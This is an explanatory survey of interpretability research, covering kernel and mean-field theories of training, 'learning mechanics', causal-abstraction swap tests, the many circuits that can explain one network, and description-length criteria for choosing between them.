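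Clean examples of a network implementing an algorithm are also rare, and most come from small networks or unusually favourable conditions. Supporters reply that researchers may be looking at the wrong level, like someone who searches a games console's transistors for the rules of Donkey Kong. That may be true, but then failing to find a program hardly counts against the hypothesis.

Addition in language models is a harder case for them, because a short program for addition exists. Nikankin and colleagues compared versions of Pythia-6.9B saved during training. The earliest version that could add well already did most of its arithmetic with the rules of thumb, and later versions refined those rules without switching to a more compact method. This collection of rules could be called a program, but it isn't the simplest one for addition.

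Supporters regard two problems as unsolved. The first is how to divide smoothly changing weights into separate programs. For example, if we gradually change the weights and biases of the exclusive-or network that counts its inputs into those of the one that compares them, the network halfway between outputs 0, −0.25, 1 and 0.75 for the four inputs. It neither counts nor compares, and there is no obvious point at which one program ends and the other begins. Some researchers hope to draw such boundaries with singular learning theory, which studies changes in the weights that leave the output the same. If a neuron is never active, for instance, its outgoing weights can change without affecting the output, and the network behaves like a smaller one without it.

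The other problem is speed. Even practical versions of Solomonoff's method take exponentially long because there are so many programs to try. Training only makes small adjustments that reduce the current error, and nobody has explained why these lead to good programs so quickly.

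## Can a network be understood without naming its parts?

Describing how a network is trained takes far less text than describing the trained network. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. These lines specify the architecture, the loss function and the learning rule, all of which students learn to understand in an ordinary course. Training then sets millions of weights. Anyone can inspect them, but nobody Lillicrap and Kording know feels able to say how the network tells a cat from a dog. They conclude that, at least for now, researchers should try to understand how networks learn rather than how trained networks work, and they recommend the same for brains.

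### Three rules for tic-tac-toe

Lillicrap and Kording's argument depends on the weights having no short description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to never lose. Nobody has found a similar set of rules for Go, and Lillicrap and Kording expect that any small set would leave out a lot that matters. Everyday knowledge is also hard to condense. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and they are red in a famous song. No principle implies these facts, so a network has to store them. When they wrote, attempts to compress image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, had stalled at about 100,000 parameters, and people couldn't understand even the compressed versions.

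They accept that someone may yet find a compact description, and they suggest a demanding test, which is whether a person who had one could write a strong network without training it. Olah and colleagues did this for a very small part of a network when they set a curve detector's weights by hand.

The training recipe explains some things that a list of parts can't. For example, the penalty on large weights explains why the modular addition network switched from memorising to a general method. But the recipe doesn't reveal that the network adds by rotation, which five frequencies it uses, or that a particular model miscounts brackets in long lists. Running the same code on the same data would reproduce the model, but we would again have only a list of weights. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) considers a case where we know a network's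 connections, its learning rule and everything it was trained on, and still asks what it would mean to understand the network.

The argument is also weaker against partial descriptions. An account of the bracket circuit fits in a paragraph and predicted new mistakes, although it leaves out nearly everything else the model does. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a model's complexity, measured by the length of its shortest description or similar quantities, also usually drops when it switches from memorising to generalising. But modular addition, like tic-tac-toe, has a short rule, and a network that stores facts about balloons may not compress nearly as well.

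### Predicting from similar examples

Another way to avoid naming parts is to describe the network statistically. The simplest theory of this kind assumes that training changes each weight only slightly, so the output changes almost linearly with the weights:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + g(x)·(w − w₀)

Here f₀(x) is the output before training, w₀ the initial weights and w the current ones. The gradient g(x) has one number for each weight, which gives the effect of a small change in that weight on the output for x. Training on an example x′ moves the weights along g(x′), so its effect on the output for x is proportional to the dot product of the two gradients:

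K(x, x′) = g(x)·g(x′)

K is called a kernel, and it measures how similar the network treats two inputs as being. For example, take a network with two neurons, f(x) = a1·ReLU(w1·x) + a2·ReLU(w2·x), where a1, a2 and w1 are 1 and w2 is −1. With the weights in the order a1, a2, w1, w2, its gradients are:

```
g(1)  = (1, 0, 1,  0)       K(1, 1)  = 2
g(2)  = (2, 0, 2,  0)       K(1, 2)  = 4
g(-1) = (0, 1, 0, -1)       K(1, -1) = 0
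```

The network outputs 1 for the input 1. Suppose the right answer is 2 and we take one training step of size 0.1. The kernel predicts that the output will rise by 0.2 for the input 1 and by 0.4 for the input 2, and stay the same for −1. The actual changes are 0.21, 0.42 and 0. They differ slightly from the predictions because the step changes both a1 and w1, which the network multiplies together.

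If the approximation holds throughout training, the final output for x is f₀(x) plus a weighted sum of K(x, x′) over the training examples x′. We can then explain a prediction by the training examples that x resembles, without referring to any neuron.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the kernel description becomes exact for a standard type of network as its layers grow infinitely wide. The kernel then depends only on the network's depth, its nonlinear function and the size of its random initial weights, and it stays constant during training. Each neuron contributes a vanishing share of the sum, so no single neuron matters. Each neuron's activation also changes less as the layers grow, but together these changes still have a large effect.

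The kernel also predicts what a network learns first. With a squared-error loss, the kernel splits the error into components that shrink as e^(−λt), where t is the training time and each component has its own λ. If λ is 1 for one component and 0.01 for another, then at t = 5, 0.7% of the first remains and 95% of the second.

### Networks that barely change inside

The theory's weakness is that the network's internal representations stay almost as they were at the random start. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call this "lazy training" and trace it to the scale of the output, not to width itself. If the output is multiplied by a large enough number, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the data. They compared lazy and normal training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes:

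| Network | Test accuracy, normal training | Test accuracy, lazy training |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 89.7% | 61.7% |
| ResNet | 91.0% | 56.7% |

The lazy networks did worse even than an older method that uses random, unlearned features, which reached 84.2%. They also misclassified about 40% of their own training images, so part of the gap comes from poor optimisation. Chizat and colleagues cite a linearised network, designed to avoid this problem, that reached 77.4%, still well below normal training.

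Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, show more directly that the kernel limit leaves out feature learning. They used Word2Vec, a method that gives words with similar meanings similar vectors. In the kernel limit, the trained vectors for American cities and states look essentially random, while in a different infinite-width limit, cities and states separate into two groups. Yang and Hu also prove that, across a broad family of ways to scale a network, an infinitely wide network that trains stably either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. The kernel account therefore can't explain the curve detectors and number circles that researchers find in trained networks.

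The limit a network approaches depends on how its output is scaled. Suppose the output is the sum of n neurons' contributions, divided by √n. To raise the output by 1, each contribution has to change by only 1/√n, which is 0.01 for 10,000 neurons. If the sum is divided by n instead, each contribution has to change by 1 however wide the network is, so the neurons can't stay nearly the same.

### Neurons as a gas

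With the second scaling, one can still ignore individual neurons by tracking their distribution. This is mean-field theory, which Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, developed for networks with one hidden layer. Swapping two neurons, along with their weights, changes nothing, so the error depends only on how many neurons have each combination of weights:

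error = constant + 2·(average of V over neurons) + (average of U over pairs of neurons)

V is low for a neuron whose output tends to match the right answer, and U is high for two neurons that respond alike. Training therefore pulls neurons towards useful weights and pushes apart neurons that do the same thing. Mei and colleagues compare the neurons to particles in a gas. When there are enough neurons, a single equation for their density replaces the separate equations for each neuron.

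Mei and colleagues tested the equation on a network of 800 neurons that had to separate two clouds of points with the same centre but different spreads. No direction is special in this task, so only the overall size of each neuron's weights matters. The equation closely predicted how the distribution of these sizes changed during training. They acknowledge that their examples are unrealistic, because they chose very simple data to make the calculations possible.

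*Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2022) extends this approach to deep networks. Each neuron in a layer acts like an independent draw from a distribution that changes during training. The distribution depends on a set of kernels, and the kernels are averages over the distribution, so a computer has to calculate each from the other repeatedly until they are consistent. One number in the theory sets how strongly features change, and setting it to zero recovers the fixed kernel.

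Lillicrap and Kording distrust the comparison with a gas, at least for brains, because each brain cell may be unique and keep traces of the animal's whole life, while the atoms of a gas are identical and soon lose any trace of their past. Mean-field theory partly answers this objection, since its neurons can differ and their distribution reflects everything that happened in training. But the theory is most useful when many neurons do similar things. Chizat and colleagues trained 20 neurons to imitate a network of three. When the initial weights were small, the neurons aligned with the original three. Describing this result as "three groups of neurons" comes close to naming the network's parts.

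Language models may be harder to understand without naming their parts. Changing one "say a capital" neuron in Llama 3.1 8B switched most answers from a capital to a state, so some individual neurons matter there. If a model has a few neurons for each of thousands of rare facts, a distribution detailed enough to show those neurons would be about as long as a list of them.

### The case for a "learning mechanics"

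Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that work of this kind is growing into a general theory, which they call "learning mechanics". It would predict important statistics of the training process, the hidden representations, the final weights and the network's performance. They want it to start from first principles, make numerical predictions that experiments can test, and state where it stops applying. It would not describe everything, just as a map at the full resolution of the world would be too big to use. They collect five kinds of evidence:

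| Evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| Cases with exact solutions | Deep networks without nonlinear functions learn the strongest patterns in the data first |
| Informative limits | Infinitely wide networks either keep a fixed kernel or learn features |
| Simple empirical laws | Error falls as a power law as computing power, data or model size grows |
| Understanding of training settings | With the right scaling, the best learning rate for a small model also suits a large one |
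| Behaviour shared by different networks | Image generators with different designs turn the same random noise into nearly identical images |

Another of their empirical laws concerns the sharpness of the loss, meaning its curvature in the direction where it curves most. When a network trains on all its data at every step with a learning rate η, the sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and stays there. In a simple bowl-shaped loss with curvature s, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − η·s, so the weights approach the bottom only if s is below 2/η, which is 20 when η is 0.1. At a curvature of 19 the factor is −0.9, so the weights overshoot the bottom but get closer each time, while at 21 it is −1.1 and they move further away. In real networks, these growing swings push the weights towards flatter areas, which brings the sharpness back down. Simon and colleagues report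 that this explanation, which doesn't require knowing what any weight is for, yields predictions of the weights' path that closely match experiments.

Other parts of the evidence are less complete. Nobody can yet reliably predict the exponents of the power laws from the data and the architecture. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic response by a researcher in the field, calls predicting them a good test, because each exponent is a single number that depends on the data, the architecture and the training method together. And how much the representations of different networks converge depends on the measure of similarity.

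Much of the theory relies on what Simon and colleagues call the "Discretization Hypothesis", the belief that real networks are rough approximations to infinitely large ones, much as a weather model approximates a continuous atmosphere with a grid. They say it would be false if finite size gave networks some general benefit that they couldn't get any other way. Elhage and colleagues also suggested that real networks imitate larger ones, but their larger network has a neuron for each feature, so its individual neurons would matter.

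### Physics, biology and auditing

Simon and colleagues don't want learning mechanics to replace research that names parts. They compare learning mechanics to physics, and they compare mechanistic interpretability, the study of features and circuits, to biology. They say a mathematical theory will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself, since nobody can write down a formula that separates pictures of dogs from pictures of cats.

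They think it could instead test the assumptions behind interpretability, such as that features are directions or that a circuit uses only a few of the network's components. It might also show when training produces such structure. Defining "feature" precisely is one of their open problems. In return, interpretability gives theorists specific things to explain. For example, the circles in networks that do modular addition have already led to mathematical work on why such networks learn them.

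*Quick Paper Review*, a critical response on the Alignment Forum, finds the case for some theory stronger than the case for a broad or useful one. It argues that learning mechanics has mostly explained results researchers already knew, and that its main practical success is in how to scale settings such as the learning rate, which engineers could also work out by experiment or from toy models. The review says that learning mechanics offers "no hope to understand the algorithms learned by any particular network", let alone a rigorous way to audit one.

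A commenter on the review replies that if a sophisticated theory of learning still explains little about the best language models, the missing complexity may be in the data, much as Lillicrap and Kording argued about balloons. The reviewer doubts this, because how a network generalises depends on its architecture and training as well as its data. Simon and colleagues list a theory of data among their open problems. But even a good theory of both data and learning would only predict what networks of a certain kind tend to learn. Someone would still have to examine a particular model to find out whether it had learned something dangerous.

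## How can rival descriptions of the same network be compared?

More than one description may fit a particular model, as happened with the clock and pizza accounts of modular addition. Ablation often can't decide between such accounts, because it shows that a part matters but not what the part does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* gives an example from zebra finches. When researchers briefly silence one brain region involved in song, the bird's singing breaks down at once, but birds that permanently lose the region recover their song. The silencing evidently disturbs other regions too, so the breakdown doesn't show what this region itself does.

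A more informative experiment changes what a part supposedly represents, then checks whether the network behaves as the description predicts.

### Swapping a variable between two runs

The theory behind this experiment is causal abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat the network and a proposed algorithm as two sets of variables that affect one another. A mapping translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if these two procedures always give the same result:

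```
change the network     -->  run it             -->  translate the result

translate the change   -->  make the change    -->  run the algorithm
                            in the algorithm
```

Consider a task that psychologists give to young children and chimpanzees. There are two pairs of objects, and the question is whether the pairs are alike in being equal or unequal. With numbers, (1, 1) and (0, 0) are alike because both pairs are equal, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) are alike because both are unequal. An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables:

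```
B1 = are x1 and x2 equal?
B2 = are x3 and x4 equal?
answer = do B1 and B2 agree?
```

The following network is a simplified version of one in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025):

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 - x2)      h2 = ReLU(x2 - x1)
h3 = ReLU(x3 - x4)      h4 = ReLU(x4 - x3)

y = |h1 + h2 - h3 - h4|      (0 means "yes", 1 means "no")
```

Suppose someone proposes that h1 and h2 together hold B1, and that both are zero when the first pair is equal. To test this, we run the network on a "base" input, (1, 1, 0, 1), and on a "source" input, (0, 1, 0, 0). We then run the base input again, but overwrite h1 and h2 with the values they had on the source input.

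| Run | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| Source | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| Base with h1 and h2 from the source | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |

The algorithm predicts this result. The swap changes B1 from "equal" to "unequal", and the base's second pair is also unequal, so the answer should become "yes". Both original answers were "no", so the "yes" can't have been copied from the source.

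Researchers repeat the test with many inputs and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps in which the network gives the algorithm's answer. Here, all 256 combinations of base and source pass. Testing the claim that h2 alone holds B1 would give only 168 passes, or 66%. For example, h2 is 0 when the source's first pair is (1, 0), so copying h2 wouldn't transfer the information that the pair is unequal.

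Swap tests can therefore compare neurons with directions. Geiger and others trained a network on a version of this task and found no groups of neurons that worked as B1 and B2. But when they rotated a layer's activation space and swapped some of the rotated coordinates, the network responded as the algorithm predicts. They found the rotation by training it to make the swaps succeed.

### When the mapping does the work

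A more flexible mapping can find variables that a system never computes. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a system that stores only whether the first pair is equal (D1) and the final answer (D2), which it computes directly from all four inputs. It never compares the second pair separately. But the second pair is equal (B2) exactly when D1 and D2 agree, so a mapping can calculate B2 from them. To change B1 without changing B2, an experimenter flips both D1 and D2. Every swap then gives the right answer, although many people would deny that the system uses the algorithm.

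Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a suitable mapping exists for almost any network and any algorithm that solves the same task. Their theorem has five conditions:

1. There are no more possible inputs than whole numbers, which is true of texts.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. Every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output.
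4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network solves the task.

Because no two inputs share the same activations, a complicated enough mapping can identify the input from its activations. It can then compute the algorithm's variables for that input and, after a swap, produce activations that make the rest of the network give the algorithm's answer. The mapping has to contain complete information about how the network responds, which Sutter and colleagues describe as extreme overfitting.

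They also tried this with language models, using sentences like one in which Mary and John go to a store and the model has to predict who gets the drink. Their algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using a mapping that was either linear or a small invertible neural network.

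With an eight-layer network as the mapping, the largest model had almost perfect swap scores throughout training, even at the start, when its weights were still random. It began to learn the task only around training step 3,000. Untrained models of the other sizes also scored perfectly, including two sizes that never learn the task. These models don't meet the theorem's last condition, so the problem also occurs in cases the theorem doesn't cover. With the linear mapping, the largest model's score rose roughly in line with its accuracy and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

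A mapping that exists in theory may still be hard to find. In a small network trained on the two-pairs task, accuracy for one of three algorithms stayed near 50%, about the level of guessing, with every mapping the researchers tried. They suspect their mapping network was too small. In the language models, the learned mapping also failed on sentences with names that weren't in its training data.

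Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers face a dilemma. A linear mapping keeps the test informative, but researchers who use one must assume that networks represent variables as directions, which is part of what they want to find out. A very flexible mapping avoids this assumption, but researchers learn little about the network from a high score. The choice of mapping also affects where a variable seems to be. In the small network, linear mappings worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, while flexible mappings worked almost perfectly in all three.

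### Eighty-five circuits for exclusive-or

Several descriptions can pass even when the mappings are simple. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or. The network was small enough for them to run every possible circuit on its own, and 85 circuits always gave the right output.

They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate. If a neuron's activations for the four inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2, its label could be "at least one input is on" or "both are on", depending on where we draw the line between off and on. The labels also have to be consistent with each other. In the textbook network that counts its inputs, h1 has these activations, but only the first label works. With the second, h1 and h2 would have the same label, so the output would no longer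 follow from the labels. In the trained network, far more labels passed this check. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent sets of labels, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

Méloux and colleagues also started from two possible algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that passed every swap test. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. In another experiment, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 for networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 for those with five. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

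The disagreement is somewhat smaller than these numbers suggest. Two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection, and exclusive-or has only four cases. The circuits also had to work only in isolation, which is an easier test than the damaging ablations that Bushnaq and colleagues used on pieces of the weights. But the 159 matches passed a proper causal test, and they include different algorithms.

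Larger models have the same problem. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour, and attributes this to the huge number of possible combinations. Suppose six connections add 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to the right answer, and the model gives that answer whenever the total is above 9. The connections worth 6 and 4 are enough, and so are those worth 5, 3 and 2, though the two circuits have no connections in common. Twenty connections can be combined in more than a million ways. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports evidence of several valid circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

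*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of the neuron groups that a typical study would report, in language models from three families. Alternative subsets were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. In one experiment, setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their activations with those from other inputs.

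The choice of units also involves a trade-off. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks with circuits made of single neurons. The circuits made of heads and blocks stay much the same across examples of a task, but they are also similar for unrelated tasks, because they consist mostly of the same MLP blocks. Neuron circuits differ more between tasks, but they also vary from one example of a task to the next.

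### Implementing an algorithm and explaining a network

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and still defend causal abstraction. In their view, a network that passes with a complicated mapping implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but the algorithm needn't explain much about the network. A good explanation should also predict what happens in new situations. Suppose the explanation for a child's success at the two-pairs task with shapes and faces is that the child compares two relations. The child should then also solve the task with arrows pointing up or down. If the child fails, the explanation was wrong or too general.

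The same test works for language models. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a 2025 study by Huang and others, in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict how models would handle changed versions of a task. For example, a model asked whether a price lies between two numbers might be given the price in Turkish lira. The flexible mappings that failed on unfamiliar names would do badly on this test. But they did well on new sentences with familiar names, so the new inputs have to differ in a way that matters.

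Méloux and colleagues discuss a more practical standard: accepting any explanation that predicts and controls the behaviour well enough for its purpose. Two incompatible explanations might then be equally good. This standard is reasonable for making one particular edit, but it gives no assurance about untested cases. Méloux and colleagues also consider stricter rules, such as requiring an explanation to justify everything it leaves out of the circuit.

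Another possibility is that several descriptions are correct. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which use different basic quantities but make identical predictions. Joshi and colleagues say that evidence usually identifies a group of explanations that the available experiments can't distinguish. They compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. A new kind of experiment may therefore distinguish explanations that look equivalent today.

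A well-chosen pair of interventions can sometimes distinguish between rival descriptions of the same network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* describes a study of mice preparing a movement, in which both halves of the brain showed similar activity. Each half might have maintained its activity independently, or they might have supported each other. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to normal. When they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the mouse had to move. The halves are therefore partly redundant, and one can restore the other.

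The same paper recommends looking for what stays constant when the training run, task or model size changes. It cites studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent while the components implementing it changed. Sparse autoencoder features often change between runs but can still span the same subspaces. A description at the more stable level is less likely to depend on accidental details of one model. Researchers may not need to identify the algorithm before testing whether two models share an interpretation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats two interpretations as equivalent if all the networks that could implement them are equivalent, and bases such a test on this idea.

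### Counting the bits

Simplicity is another way to choose, but it has to be weighed against accuracy. The minimum description length principle measures both in bits:

total length = bits for the description + bits to correct its errors

Suppose a network answers "yes" or "no" to 1,000 inputs. Listing its answers takes 1,000 bits. If we use a rule instead, we also have to list the inputs where the rule is wrong, and it takes about 10 bits to pick out one input in 1,000. For some made-up rules, the totals might be:

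| Description | Bits for the rule | Errors | Bits for the errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of all the answers | – | – | – | 1,000 |
| Crude rule | 50 | 40 | 400 | 450 |
| Better rule | 200 | 5 | 50 | 250 |
| Exact rule | 600 | 0 | 0 | 600 |

The better rule is neither the shortest nor the most accurate. The exact rule uses 400 more bits to remove five errors, so it probably describes accidental details.

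This approach also suggests addressing the mapping problem by counting the bits for the mapping as well. A mapping that contains a whole neural network would then need to remove many errors to beat a simple rotation. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers proposed something similar for probes, which raised the same question of how complicated a tool can be before it does the computation itself. Researchers never agreed on an answer.

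One difficulty is that the number of bits depends on the language of the description. "Plural noun" is short if the language has a word for it and long if we have to define it in terms of letters. Close results are also hard to interpret. Méloux and colleagues doubt that we should reject an explanation just because it has one more node than a completely different rival. Simplicity also didn't single out one explanation in their experiments.

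We have some reason to expect short descriptions to predict well. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that a learner facing a hard task may rely on the same regularities that let us describe the task briefly. But this is only a tendency, since the language models that add with a collection of rules of thumb didn't learn the shortest method.

A simple description with a few errors can explain more than an exact one. Suppose a network solves the two-pairs task except that it treats one unequal pair as equal. Using the simple algorithm, we can explain the wrong answer by saying that the network misjudged that pair. If we add the exception to the algorithm, it reproduces every answer, but we can no longer use it to identify the mistake.

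### Why a short description can be hard to follow

A short, accurate description can still explain nothing to its reader. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, connect understanding with compression, but point out that a zip file doesn't generally help anyone understand the original. A zip program replaces repeated passages with references to earlier ones, so a person would have to expand the file before reading it. Researchers therefore have to judge intelligibility separately from length, by testing descriptions on readers. They could ask people to use a description to predict the network's answer to a new input, or the effect of an edit to the network.

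Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two meanings of "faithful". An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. The explanations "count the inputs" and "compare the inputs" are each behaviourally faithful to both exclusive-or networks on ordinary inputs, but each is explanatorily faithful to only one.

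They go further and argue that every network has a single ideal explanation in terms of its learned internal structure. This seems to conflict with the thousands of explanations that Méloux and colleagues found for one small network. Both claims could be true if the usual tests are too weak to pick out the ideal explanation, but then researchers wouldn't know when they had found it.

People might also be unable to understand the ideal explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" is the opposite conjecture, that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. They present it as an unproven assumption that the whole field depends on. The clock and pizza algorithms support it, while the circuit of 150 weight pieces for "The princess lost" gives less reason for optimism.

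### Who has to understand the description?

The conjecture matters less if people aren't the only readers of these descriptions. Language models already label neurons and features and sort them into groups. Barez and colleagues list automated interpretability and models that interpret themselves among six research directions, and discuss safeguards for both. An AI system might be able to use a circuit with 100,000 connections that no person could follow. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that good explanations suit the goals and limits of whoever uses them, so a description that is useless to a person could still be intelligible to a machine.

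Automatic labels are only as trustworthy as the scores used to check them, and many of those scores are poor. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* examines 18 of them with two tests. One randomly deletes half of a concept's labels from the data, which makes the concept too narrow. The other adds labels where they don't belong, which makes it too broad. A sound score should fall clearly in both tests, but only five of the 18 did. The five include correlation and the overlap score that Bau and colleagues used for image classifiers. Scores failed if they used only the inputs that most strongly activate a unit. Passing both tests is necessary but doesn't prove that a score is reliable.

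Even a label that scores well may not describe what a feature does in the network, as with the neuron that is active at full stops. Automatic labels also tend to use concepts that people already have. Joshi and colleagues think that some structure in networks may need new words, and they cite a 2023 study by Schut and others in which concepts extracted from a chess program helped grandmasters improve. People may therefore be able to learn some of a network's concepts instead of translating them all into their own.

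If only an AI system can follow an explanation, people have to decide whether to trust that system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a model that nobody has looked inside to an oracle, whose predictions people can trust only for outside reasons, such as a good track record. An AI system that explains another model in terms nobody can follow would be a second oracle. People could still check its explanations with swap tests and new inputs, which work no matter who wrote the explanation, but they would find it harder to choose revealing tests. Gao and colleagues knew to try long nested lists on their model because they understood that its bracket circuit took an average.
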